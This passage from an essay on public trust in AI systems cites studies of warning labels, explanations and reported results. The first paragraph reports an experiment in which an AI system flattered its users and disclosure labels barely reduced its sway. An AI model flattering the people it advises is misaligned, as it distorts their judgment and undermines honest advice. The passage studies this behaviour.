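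Warnings can also change attitudes more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people who used an AI system that flattered them. Labels that disclosed the flattery reduced people's trust in the system's morals by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. An agency that publishes a bad test result but keeps using the model should therefore not expect the warning alone to protect the public.

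Public services can gain trust for poor reasons. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explaining an algorithm's recommendation increased both trust and trusting behaviour, whatever kind of explanation people got. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining. If so, an agency could raise trust with an explanation that contains no evidence about whether the system works. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which trust fell sharply when people read about AI's problems, such as opaque decisions, as well as its benefits. That would be a reasonable response if the problems were real, so a fall in trust after an agency publishes such problems does not mean that publishing them was a mistake.

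Jacovi and Miller propose a better test of whether trust is warranted, which is to measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. Tausch and colleagues did something similar by telling participants that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. The reported returns changed trust much more than the certificate or proof had. But one investment can succeed or fail because of the market, so participants responded strongly to a result that may have been luck, even though they had hardly responded to a proof that the adviser worked as intended.
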